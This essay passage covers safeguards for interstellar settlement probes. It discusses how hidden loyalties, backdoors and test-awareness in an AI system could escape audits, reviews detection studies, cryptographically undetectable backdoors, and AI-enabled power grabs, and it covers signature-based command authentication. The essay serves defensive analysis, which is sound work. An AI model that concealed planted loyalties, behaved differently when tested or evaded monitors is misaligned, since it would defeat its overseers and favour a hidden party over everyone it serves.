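Claimants could entrust the galaxies to a single AI that serves none of them in particular. In the night-watchman essay, the major powers first agree on the AI's duties in writing, then monitor its training closely enough to be sure that nobody has given it a secret purpose. The AI would stop anyone from claiming large parts of space too early, but it would not decide who eventually got them.

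The main danger is capture, because control of an enforcer strong enough to be credible becomes the biggest prize available, as Forethought observes. Forethought hopes that joint design could make an AI enforcer tamper-proof and its motives easy to verify, but that would take better tests of an AI's real aims than anyone has now. Forethought separately proposes putting an enforcer on every probe, but says it would probably oppose this if nobody could guarantee that the enforcers would stick to their narrow set of rules.

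Capture could also happen gradually, through the people who interpret the AI's duties. The night-watchman essay considers a panel for unclear cases but leaves open who would appoint it. Changing the duties would require a consensus of the major powers. The essay warns against naming those powers, since a rule that mentioned the United States and China could preserve their influence long after they stopped being major powers. One commenter doubts that a purely neutral AI is possible, because training an AI to behave in one way can change its behaviour much more broadly. An AI trained to be a good watchman would probably pick up other values too.

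In a 2021 online discussion of launching before ownership is decided, the researcher who made the original proposal suggested a way to do without a neutral AI. People could buy a share of every ship and send a delegate they trusted, such as a copy of a simulated mind that already represented them at home. Each delegate could be openly partisan, and each claimant would have to trust only its own.

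A probe could carry a few hundred delegates without weight becoming a problem. If each delegate needed three grams of storage, 200 of them would add 600 grams to Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator and raise the launch time for the fusion fleet from six hours to about five days. A separate delegate for each of eight billion people would add 24,000 tonnes to every probe and raise the launch time to more than 500,000 years, so most people would have to share a delegate.

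The delegates' main problem would be deadlock. If each of 200 delegates had an independent 99% chance of approving a sensible step, all 200 would approve it only 13% of the time. Majority voting would solve this, but then 101 delegates could take the galaxy from the other 99, and no court would be near enough to stop them. The delegates could also make their own deal on arrival and ignore any later decision from home. The researcher mentioned a weaker version in which delegates only advise whoever controls the ship. Such delegates could not cause a deadlock, but could not protect the people who sent them either.

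Rivals who trusted neither a shared AI nor a vote could each send a custodian to watch the other's. The night-watchman essay sketches a version for Earth, in which a Chinese AI oversees the United States and its allies and an American AI oversees everyone else. It leaves open what would happen if the American AI tried to prevent an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese AI tried to stop it from intervening.

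In a distant galaxy, that kind of dispute could become a war. Forethought argues that two powers can keep a stable balance only if each can see what the other has, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. Self-replicating factories make it hard to rule out a decisive breach. If industry doubles every month, a custodian that secretly started a week early would be about 17% larger than its rival, and one that started a month early would be twice as large. A small lead would be less dangerous if defenders had the advantage, but each custodian could then keep its part of the galaxy indefinitely, so the galaxy would be partitioned instead of held in trust.

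Another commenter on the night-watchman essay would give rival watchmen separate territories from the start. That would reduce the risk of war, but a party whose AI was the only guard in a galaxy would in effect control it. Drawing lots for the territories would help only on average. Fisher and colleagues suggest that chatbots with different political leanings can be roughly neutral as a group. A fleet of partisan custodians could be balanced in the same way, but each galaxy would still have a biased custodian.

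A combined design looks more promising. A single custodian could do the routine work, with delegates from rival parties on board. The delegates could only block a transfer of the galaxy or a change to the custody terms. Anyone who wanted to seize the galaxy would then have to corrupt both the custodian and the delegates. A deadlock would only prolong custody, though this would again suit the preservationists.

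### Who counts as a claimant

Equal shares and equal votes mean little until someone decides who the claimants are. Dividing the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally among everyone alive today would give each person about two and a half, while dividing them equally among 200 countries would give each country 100 million. The division by country would provide about 10,000 galaxies per person in Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, but only one for about every 14 people in India.

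The list might also leave some claimants out. Patten bases neutrality on the value of giving everyone a fair opportunity to live by their own ideals, and concludes that a state owes no neutrality to ideals that would deny others this opportunity. By the same reasoning, a custodian could turn away someone who wanted a galaxy to enslave its inhabitants. But whoever judged such cases would have great power, and rival claimants would have an incentive to accuse one another of planning tyranny.

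Most of the people with a stake in the decision have not been born. The night-watchman essay imagines a treaty in 1700 that gave England's parts of Canada to the other major powers and gave England all of the Milky Way outside the Earth. It argues that the treaty should have no force today, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and did not know how much they were giving up. Both objections apply equally to a default rule written now. One commenter replies that people today would ignore such a treaty, as most countries ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands between them. A default rule would be much harder to ignore, because probes would enforce it.

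A guardian could vote on behalf of future people, but it is unclear how many votes the guardian should have. If the population grew by 1% a year, after 700 years of deliberation there would be about a thousand people for every one alive at the launch. A custodian that counted future people as claimants would also almost always side with the settlers against the preservationists, because a settled galaxy may eventually hold trillions of people who are glad to exist and would otherwise never be born. But a custodian that ignored them would leave out nearly everyone who might live there.

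Minds that run on computers raise a similar problem much sooner. They may have a claim because they are conscious and their welfare matters, or because they are powerful and a deal that left them out might not last. But they could multiply quickly. If the copies of one mind doubled every day, they would outnumber today's humans in 33 days. A commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that people could clone themselves to win more in each round of a staged allocation. The critique's writer replies that the rules could treat all the clones of a person as one claimant.

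Making copies share the original's claim would remove the incentive to create them, but a copy that had lived apart from the original for a thousand years would be a different person in most ways that matter. If children also had to share their parents' claim, nobody born after the launch would have their own. A custodian cannot give every new mind an equal claim and also stop claimants from creating minds in order to win. One compromise is to guarantee every mind a hearing and a fixed minimum to live on, but divide the votes equally among the family lines that existed at launch. Members of small families would then have more say than members of large ones.

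The custodian's own AI might also have a claim. If it were conscious and had looked after a galaxy for 10 billion years, ignoring its interests would be hard to justify, but a custodian with a claim would no longer be neutral. Engineers would therefore have good reason to build an AI that did not want to keep the galaxy, or to decide before launch what it would receive for handing the galaxy over.

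## Checking before launch that the probes' AI has no hidden loyalty

After agreeing on a custodian's duties, claimants would still have to find out whether its engineers had secretly trained it to favour somebody. A hidden loyalty is an AI system's concealed disposition to serve a particular person or group against its stated instructions. In the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) list hidden loyalties among the ways a small group could use AI to seize power, along with AI workforces that openly serve an institution's leaders and exclusive access to the most capable systems. Claimants could refuse to launch a probe that served a rival only if they knew about its loyalty.

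### Loyalties, errors and unintended goals

Suppose a probe hands a galaxy to the wrong claimant. Its AI has a hidden loyalty only if an engineer deliberately trained it to prefer that claimant. It may instead have misread the instruction, which would be an ordinary error. Or training may have left it with a goal that nobody intended, such as keeping its factories busy, so it chose the claimant most likely to let it keep building.

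A hidden loyalty is probably the hardest of these to find, because whoever plants it may know which tests the inspectors plan to run and design it to pass them. Ordinary testing turns up many errors, and nobody designs an unintended goal to get past inspectors, although a capable AI might learn to conceal one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses deliberately engineered misalignment separately from the accidental kind, and a probe's inspectors would have to do the same.

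A loyalty can also be broader than a backdoor, which links a fixed trigger, such as a code phrase, to a fixed response. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) points out that a loyal model could act in many circumstances and in ways that nobody specified in advance. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes the extreme case, a model that works for an attacker in all sorts of situations without any trigger. A builder would want a broad loyalty if they could not foresee what a probe would find in another galaxy. But a loyalty that affects more situations gives inspectors more chances to notice it.

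### Why probes are the hardest case

A company that finds a fault in an AI model can withdraw and repair it, but nobody can recall a probe after launch. People at home could send a correction, but a probe that served someone else would have no reason to accept it. Most probes could never report home, and a disloyal one close enough to do so could send false reports.

If the probes' AI had a hidden loyalty, every copy would inherit it, and the error correction that keeps the custody terms intact for billions of years would preserve the loyalty too. The loyalty might not affect what a probe did until the day it had to hand over the galaxy, so even a billion years of good behaviour would be little evidence that the AI had no such loyalty.

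Inspectors would have more time than people who test AI systems today, because a century's delay would lose so few galaxies. Engineers could finish the probe's AI, freeze it, and go on testing it for decades with new tools. Anyone who had planted a loyalty would have had to hide it from methods that did not exist at the time. Inspectors would lose this advantage if a rival were about to launch.

### Searching a model for a planted aim

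Researchers test such searches with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden aim and another tries to discover it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to keep quiet about it. Three of the four teams that investigated found the aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three could examine the training data and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model.

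A probe's inspectors could insist on the same access that the winners of the auditing game had. But people who play such a game know there is probably something to find, and one model is too small a sample to estimate a success rate.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They planted every behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

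With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. Adding a second AI that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue helped most, raising the rate to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped less, and one that pushed this activity towards honesty cut the rate to 22.3%, because the models then often admitted to faults they did not have. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had made the model. The hardest models to investigate had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On these, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

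The investigator often had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. When it audited a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The investigator was a small model from 2025, so a newer one would probably do better. However, all 56 audited models had something to find, so the experiment does not show how often an auditor would raise a false alarm. This matters because a claimant who wanted to delay the launch could exploit one.

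Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to favour one politician, but only in narrow circumstances, then tested five ways of questioning them to reveal the loyalty. Auditors who did not know whom the models had been trained to favour found nothing, even when they knew the circumstances. When they were given the politician's name, the best method revealed the loyalty in 17% of one model's answers, and most combinations of model and method did worse.

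This is less discouraging for a probe, because few people would have both the means and a reason to plant a loyalty, so inspectors could list the suspects. If the list had 200 names, they could ask about each in turn. If a loyal model revealed its loyalty in 10% of answers about the right name, 30 questions about that name would have a 96% chance of exposing it. But one of Lamerton and Roger's models revealed nothing in 150 answers to auditors who had the name, so finding nothing would not rule out a suspect.

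Inspectors could also check whether the AI treats some people differently from others. Lamerton and Roger repeated some tests with four other politicians in place of the one the model was loyal to. The model showed loyalty to that politician in 18% of answers and to each of the others in 4–8%. Inspectors could give a probe's AI the same dispute many times with the claimants' names swapped, and check whether its rulings depended on the facts or the names. But the auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment knew which politician and circumstances to test, and a swap test cannot detect favoritism in circumstances it leaves out.

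### Reading the model's internal activity

Auditors would need less luck if they could read a model's aims directly from its internal activity. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool meant to make this possible. One copy of a model turns a snapshot of the target model's internal activity into a written description, and a second copy is used to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild the snapshot must contain much of the same information.

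Anthropic tried the tool in another auditing game, on a model whose dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, all came from a single hidden motive. Without access to the training data, auditors found the motive 12–15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it. That is a large improvement, but a probe's AI with a hidden loyalty would still usually pass the audit.

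The descriptions can also be wrong. Anthropic found that they sometimes mention details that are not in the text the model was reading. Auditors can catch those errors by checking the text, but they cannot check a description of a motive this way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that when researchers started the training from entirely implausible descriptions, the finished tool rebuilt the snapshots almost as accurately as usual, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. An accurate reconstruction therefore does not establish that a description is true.

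None of these success rates is close to what a launch would need. Suppose claimants think there is a 10% chance that somebody has planted a loyalty. If an audit that detects 58% of planted behaviours finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 4.5%. Reducing it to one in 55 million, the most risk that a century's head start could justify, would take about 18 clean audits in a row, or more than 60 at the 22% detection rate. Even these numbers assume that the audits are independent, when in practice a tool that misses a loyalty once is likely to miss it again.

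### When a model recognises a test

Audits also assume that a model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Models do not always state such suspicions. Anthropic's text tool found signs of them in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour during coding, although the model never mentioned them, and on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark. The figure was below 1% in real conversations, which suggests that the model can often distinguish them from tests.

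A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much to discount good behaviour in a test. The discount would be largest for a probe, because inspectors could only simulate its arrival in another galaxy, and the real arrival would come long after the inspectors had died.

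Other sources of evidence are also getting weaker. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit and monitor. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is that models write down their reasoning as they work. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

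Lindsey gives this as a reason to examine internal activity directly. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full explanation of how neural networks work, but now prioritises research that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. It does not yet consider its text-reading tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Those priorities make sense for a company that releases models every few months and can correct its mistakes, but claimants to a galaxy would need something closer to the full explanation.

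### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools might not be enough to find a hidden loyalty. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. They imagine a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on ordinary applications, but the firm can get any application approved by changing a few digits.

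One of their proofs covers any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester who can run the model but not look inside it has no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from an honest model. The other proof is stronger but covers only two simple kinds of model. In this proof, the testers can see the weights and all the training data. The firm follows the agreed training method exactly and cheats only in choosing the random numbers that the method starts from. The testers still cannot detect the cheating, even when they see those numbers.

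Both proofs assume that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. A future discovery could make some of these backdoors detectable, which is another reason to keep testing a frozen design for a long time. The stronger proof also does not cover an AI that could run a probe, but that does not mean such an AI would be safe.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on backdoors planted through training data. If an attacker can influence a model only through training labels that mark which inputs should trigger the hidden behaviour, the model must learn the trigger rule from those labels. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko tested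 this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that both worked and was too hard for the defender to learn.

The result has two large gaps. The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a probe's inspectors might have none. The result also leaves out every other way to influence a model, including random numbers and direct changes to the weights. Kaneko notes that earlier researchers have hidden backdoors in both of these ways.

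Another response is to remove a backdoor without finding it. A little extra training may not be enough, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can help, but only if the defender knows roughly how much a trigger changes an input. In 2025 Goldwasser and others found ways to remove some backdoors without detecting them when the task has a simple mathematical structure, but deciding who is entitled to a galaxy has no such structure.

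### Witnessing the training

If inspectors cannot always find a hidden loyalty in a finished model, they can try to monitor everything that goes into it. The partners in a joint launch system could agree on the training program and data, share both with one another, and each run the training on their own computers. If they all got identical weights, nobody could have altered the weights afterwards. This would multiply the cost of training by the number of partners, but that cost would be small compared with the cost of taking apart a planet. Ordinary AI training does not repeat exactly, because rounding depends on the order in which computers add numbers, so engineers would have to fix the order of every calculation.

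The random numbers need special care, since the strongest undetectable backdoors depend on them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several parties could generate them together. Each partner picks a number and publishes a fingerprint of it, a short code that is easy to compute from the number but practically impossible to reverse. Once all the fingerprints are public, the partners reveal their numbers and combine them. If even one partner chose honestly at random, nobody could have steered the result. A partner who disliked the result could still refuse to reveal its number, so the agreement should treat refusal as a breach and require the others to repeat the draw without that partner.

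Witnesses would then have ruled out tampering with the random numbers and the weights, so an attacker would mainly have to tamper with the program or the data. Kaneko's result gives some hope about the data, but it covers only labels, not examples an attacker has specially constructed. Inspecting the data has also worked better in practice than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had an AI rate 100 random conversations from each training set by how worrying they were. The AI picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the set, though it raised more false alarms than when the share was higher.

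A sample that small would miss a rarer problem. If a thousand planted documents lay among a billion, a random sample of a million would have a 37% chance of containing none of them. The partners would have to read every document, which only AI systems could do, and each partner should use its own system.

Goldwasser and colleagues note that such methods can show only that someone followed a given training procedure. The methods give much less protection when the provider also supplies the expertise to write that procedure. Seven partners could faithfully reproduce a training program whose bias none of them understood, and each would end up with an identical copy of a disloyal AI.

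### Checking the software and its tools

The probes would also carry ordinary software, which the partners could check with reproducible builds. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into instructions for a machine. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same result. Each partner could read the source, compile it and compare the result with what the factory had loaded into the probes.

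The compiler itself could be compromised. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that would insert a backdoor into a program and pass this behavior on to any new version of the compiler, leaving no trace in the source code. Partners can guard against this by using compilers with separate origins. The same problem arises when one AI helps to build another. If an AI with a hidden loyalty selected the training data for the probe's AI, it could pass the loyalty on, and witnesses who watched only the final training would see nothing wrong. They would have to check every AI that had contributed, back to tools simple enough for people to examine.

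For small pieces of software, engineers can go further and prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page says language models are making such proofs feasible at a much larger scale. Nobody can write a mathematical specification of loyalty, but a limit is easy to specify. A small program between the AI and its factories could count the factories and block any order that would exceed the number in the custody terms. It could also compare the software in each new copy with the approved version.

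Such a gate would help against a loyalty that inspectors had missed, because it would enforce the limit whatever the AI's reason for building more factories. But the proof covers only the program, not the chip that runs it or whether the limit is wise. It also does nothing about machines that lack a gate, and an AI that can design a factory can design one without the gate. Engineers could encrypt the factory blueprints and let only the gate unlock them, but a capable AI might eventually work out the designs.

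### Taking finished probes apart

Someone at the factory could still load different software into some of the probes or change their chips. Inspectors could catch this by choosing finished probes at random and taking them to pieces, down to the layers of each chip. If one probe in 1,000 is bad, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one bad probe is

$$1-(0.999)^n .$$

| Probes taken apart | Chance of finding at least one bad probe |
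|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,995 | 95% |
| 4,603 | 99% |

For a large fleet, these numbers do not depend on its size. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion fleet has about 1.5 billion probes, so a sample of 4,603 would destroy only 0.0003% of them. In a batch of exactly 1,000 with one bad probe, inspectors would have to destroy 990 to have the same 99% chance of finding it. Inspectors should therefore wait until the whole fleet is finished before drawing the sample, and use jointly generated random numbers so that no factory can predict which probes they will take.

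The arithmetic assumes that inspectors recognise a bad probe when they open it. Different software is easy to spot because its fingerprints will not match, but a subtle change to a chip is harder to spot. If inspectors noticed only 15% of the bad probes they opened, they would need to open about 30,700 probes for a 99% chance of catching at least one.

A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it appears. If inspectors took apart 2,995 probes and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was bad, but the fleet could still contain about 1.5 million bad probes. To lower that limit to one in 55 million, they would have to destroy about 165 million probes, or 11% of the fleet, and find no bad ones. A project on this scale could spare them, since at 15 tonnes each they would weigh about 2.5 billion tonnes, less than a hundred-billionth of Mercury's mass.

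Sampling can only find probes that differ from the approved design. If that design contains the hidden loyalty, every probe will match, and inspectors could take apart the entire fleet without finding a discrepancy.

### One design or many

If all the probes use one AI design, inspectors can concentrate on checking it, but any hidden loyalty they miss will reach every galaxy. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Similarly, dividing the galaxies among ten AI designs would make it very unlikely that a single hidden loyalty reached them all.

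But ten designs would have to share the inspectors, who would then be more likely to miss a hidden loyalty in each. Suppose a single design has a 1% chance of an undetected loyalty when it gets all of the inspectors' attention, and each of ten designs has a 2% chance when it gets a tenth of that attention. With ten designs, the average loss doubles from 1% to 2% of the galaxies, and the chance that at least one design is disloyal rises to 18%. Claimants who wanted the smallest average loss would choose the single design, while those who mainly feared losing everything to one rival would choose ten.

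Different designs would also help the inspectors, who could give all ten the same disputes and investigate whenever one ruled differently from the rest. An honest design might sometimes disagree with the others, but the disagreement would show the inspectors where to look, as long as at least one dispute brought out the hidden loyalty.

It may be better to put all the designs on the same probe. Suppose seven AI systems travel together, and at least five must agree before any factory runs or any galaxy changes hands. If each has an independent 1% chance of serving the same outsider, the chance that five or more do is about one in 480 million, well below one in 55 million. The extra storage would weigh a few tens of grams. If honest systems each approved a proper step 99% of the time, they would block only about one proper step in 30,000.

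Almost all of that protection depends on the seven systems being independent. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that something the designs have in common corrupts all seven, the total risk is at least one in 10,000, however many systems vote. People who work separately still tend to make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of the same program and ran a million tests on each. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. AI developers learn from the same research and train their systems on much of the same text, so those systems may have even more in common. The seven teams would need separate data, tools and AI assistants, and inspectors would have to check where each of these came from as carefully as they checked the finished designs.

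## Proving that a later instruction is genuine

Even a probe with no hidden loyalty would give a galaxy to the wrong owner if it believed a forged instruction. A probe in most reachable galaxies could not check an instruction with home, because its question would never arrive. It might receive a single message after billions of years of silence, and would have to judge it using only what it had carried since launch.

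### Signatures that anyone can check

A digital signature lets a receiver check who sent a message without sharing a secret with the sender. The sender creates two related numbers, a private key and a public key. NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) sets the US standard for one such method, in which only someone with the private key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the public key. The sender calculates the signature from the message, so it stops matching if someone changes a word. Builders would load only the public key into every probe, so a thief who took one apart would find nothing that helped to forge an order.

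Most digital signatures in use today rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of solving a related problem, the discrete logarithm. A large quantum computer could solve both quickly and work out private keys from public ones. NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and received 82 candidates. A signature standard it published in August 2024 relies only on hash functions, which turn data into fingerprints that are hard to reverse. Launch partners could also use such fingerprints to draw random numbers together.

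DI Management's *SLH-DSA* traces hash-based signatures to early work by Lamport, Diffie and Winternitz. Lamport's version is simple enough to explain in full for a one-bit message. Suppose home will eventually send either 0, meaning "settle this galaxy", or 1, meaning "preserve it".

1. Before launch, home picks two random 256-bit numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and keeps them secret.
2. It computes their hashes, *y*₀ and *y*₁, and loads both hashes into the probe.
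3. To order settlement, home broadcasts *x*₀. To order preservation, it broadcasts *x*₁.
4. The probe hashes the number it receives and checks which of its two stored hashes matches.

Forging an order to preserve the galaxy would require finding a number that hashes to *y*₁, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ (10⁷⁷) guesses, even for someone who had seen *x*₀. But home can use the pair only once, because after it has broadcast both numbers, anyone can send either order.

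To sign a longer message, home hashes it down to 256 bits and signs each bit with its own pair of secrets. If home reused those pairs for three messages, a forger would know both secrets for about 192 of the 256 bits. The forger could then find a false message whose hash matches the known secrets for the other 64 bits in about 2⁶⁴ tries, which existing computers can manage. NIST's method avoids reusing pairs by using a tree of hashes to link at least 2⁶³ separate keys to one public key of at most 64 bytes.

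A probe's enemies might have billions of years to search for its secrets. One quantum computer could find a 256-bit secret in about 2¹²⁸ steps. A trillion of them sharing the search, each taking a million billion steps a second, would need about 10 billion years. Doubling the length of the secrets would make the search about 10³⁸ times longer and add only a few kilobytes.

### Security that needs no unproved assumption

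Hash-based signatures depend on weaker assumptions than most others. NIST's method needs hashes that nobody can reverse, along with some related properties, but Quarkslab's *SLHDSA* notes that it would stay secure even if someone could easily find two messages with the same hash. Every signature scheme needs something similarly hard to reverse, because the public key must be easy to compute from the private key but hard to work back from.

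But nobody has proved that any function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A proof would also settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. NIST writes of the "presumed difficulty" of reversing a hash and plans to review its standard every five years, but a probe on a 10-billion-year flight would miss those reviews. Experts can also lose confidence in a scheme suddenly. In 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens used a laptop to break the smallest version of Rainbow in a weekend, after the signature scheme had reached the final round of NIST's selection.

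Probes could carry several signature schemes based on unrelated mathematical problems and require a valid signature under each. The security would still depend on what an attacker can compute, as Grasselli, Russo and colleagues (2025) point out about NIST's new standards in *Equivocation-resistant multiparty digital signature for quantum networks*.

Secret-key authentication can work without that assumption. In Wegman and Carter's method, home and the probe share secret numbers and use them to calculate a tag for each message. Suppose the secrets are *a* = 37 and *b* = 58, and the tag for message number *m* is the remainder when *am* + *b* is divided by 101. Message 2 gives 132, so its tag is 31. An attacker who sees this message and its tag still can't work out the tag for message 3, because every value of *a* from 0 to 100 is possible with a suitable *b*, and each gives a different tag.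 The attacker can only guess, with one chance in 101, and a faster computer does not improve the odds. With a 100-digit prime in place of 101, the chance would be at most one in 10⁹⁹.

A second message with the same *a* and *b* would let the attacker solve for both. Home can keep *a* and use a fresh *b* for each message, which needs little storage. A million messages with 256-bit tags would use up about 32 megabytes of shared secrets, according to Grasselli and colleagues' formula for a version of this method.

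The tags have to be long because an attacker could keep guessing. In an example from *Security aspects of the Authentication used in Quantum Cryptography*, an attacker who sends a guess every 10 seconds needs 680 years on average to hit the right tag. That is long enough to protect a cable between two cities, but far too short for probes settling a galaxy. Each extra bit doubles the time, so 64 more bits would raise the average to about 10²² years.

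The guarantee also requires the attacker to know nothing about the secret. *Direct Proof of Security of Wegman-Carter Authentication with Partially Known Key* (2013) gives a limit on the chance of a successful forgery once an attacker has seen one genuine message:

$$\varepsilon+|T|\,\varepsilon' .$$

Here *ε* is the limit when the secret is perfectly random to the attacker, |*T*| is the number of possible tags, and *ε′* measures how far the secret is from random, given what the attacker knows. With 2¹²⁸ possible tags, a leak that raised *ε′* to one in a billion billion would leave no guarantee in the worst case.

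The larger problem is that both ends hold the same secret, so anyone who read it at home or from the probe could forge orders. A probe that copied itself to every star in a galaxy would also copy the secret, and raiders who captured one copy could command the rest. The probe also could not prove to anyone else that an order came from home, because it could have calculated the tag itself, and a claimant who lost the galaxy would have good reason to suspect that it had.

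Requiring both a signature and a secret-key tag would be safer. Someone might forge the signature after a mathematical breakthrough or extract the secret key from a captured probe, but they would have to do both to forge an order. However, if home lost either key, it could no longer send any valid order.

### How spacecraft check their orders today

Today's spacecraft mostly rely on shared secrets. The main international standard is the *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), whose members include the American, Chinese, European and Russian space agencies. The control centre adds a counter to each command and uses a secret key to calculate a code from both. The spacecraft rejects a command if the code is wrong or the counter is out of date. The codes usually come from ordinary ciphers, so unlike Wegman and Carter's tags, they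 depend on the unproved assumption that the ciphers are hard to break.

Operators can load every key before launch, or load master keys and send new encrypted working keys later. They can also have the spacecraft derive working keys from a master key and a number that need not be secret. CCSDS leaves the choice of cipher open so that its members can replace one that fails. A probe in another galaxy could accept a new cipher only through a message it had checked with the old one.

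The standard is a poor model for custody in other ways. CCSDS assumes that space agencies trust each other and leaves protection against jamming to other systems. It also chose not to include non-repudiation, which would let a spacecraft prove to a third party who had sent a command. Rival claimants to a galaxy would need protection against each other and against jamming, as well as non-repudiation.

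Duc, Guyot and Perrenoud warn in *E-Laun* that one stolen master key endangers a whole mission, and that a launch company could read a satellite's keys before launch. In their strongest remedy, the satellite and the ground station each contribute a fresh random number after launch and derive new keys from them. A launch company that had copied the satellite's private key still could not work out the new keys.

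A probe could do this early in its flight. If home sent its half of the exchange a year after launch, the signal would reach a probe travelling at 99% of light speed 100 years after launch, and the reply would arrive home 99 years later. But a quantum computer could break Duc and colleagues' method, which also assumes that the launcher only reads keys and doesn't tamper with anything. A builder who had changed the probe's software could make the probe send the new keys back.

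### Splitting and replacing keys

If one person held the private key, that person would in effect own the galaxies. It would be better to give seven holders separate keys and have the probe count valid signatures than to split one key among them. A key can be split so that any *k* of *n* holders can rebuild it. For two holders out of seven, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two points fix the line, but one point alone leaves every height possible. Requiring more holders takes a curve instead of a line. But in this simple version somebody has to combine the parts to sign, and whoever runs the computer that does so can keep the whole key.

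Requiring more signatures makes it harder for thieves to forge an instruction, but also makes it more likely that the real holders will lose too many keys to issue one. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance of getting each key, and each holder has a 30% chance of losing theirs before people reach a decision. If probes require five signatures out of seven, thieves get enough keys in one case in 5,700, but the holders have only a 65% chance of still being able to sign. If probes require three, the holders' chance rises to 97%, but thieves get enough keys in one case in 39. Backup copies reduce the risk of loss but give thieves more copies to steal.

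Holders also die and equipment wears out. The internet has a working system for replacing a key on which millions of machines depend. Its address book, the Domain Name System, has one key at the top that is used to authenticate everything below. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, the operators usually use this key at four ceremonies a year that involve outside representatives, where they sometimes also replace officers or equipment.

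To replace the key itself, the operators publish a new one alongside the old one and use the old one to sign it. According to the timetable in IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the new key appeared in January 2025 and took over in October 2026, and the operators will revoke the old one in January 2027. ICANN, which coordinates the system, says that machines that update automatically must observe the new key for 30 days before trusting it. This gives the operators time to notice and withdraw a key that a thief has introduced.

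It is harder to find out whether distant machines are ready. ICANN planned its first key replacement for 2017 but carried it out in 2018. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) says that the signals showing which keys machines trusted were noisy, and that some machines reported keys the system had never used. ICANN completed the 2026 change as planned but, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), was still evaluating reports of affected systems four days later. An administrator can repair a machine that misses a key change, but nobody could repair a probe that missed one while dormant.

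Home would therefore have to send the whole chain of replacements with every instruction. One replacement a century for a million years would make 10,000 links. Even with the largest signatures NIST allows, about 50 kilobytes each, the chain would take up only 500 megabytes. But a probe that knows only the third key would accept a false fourth from anyone who had stolen the third private key. Home would have to destroy each private key as soon as it had used that key to sign the next one.

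### Cancellations that arrive late

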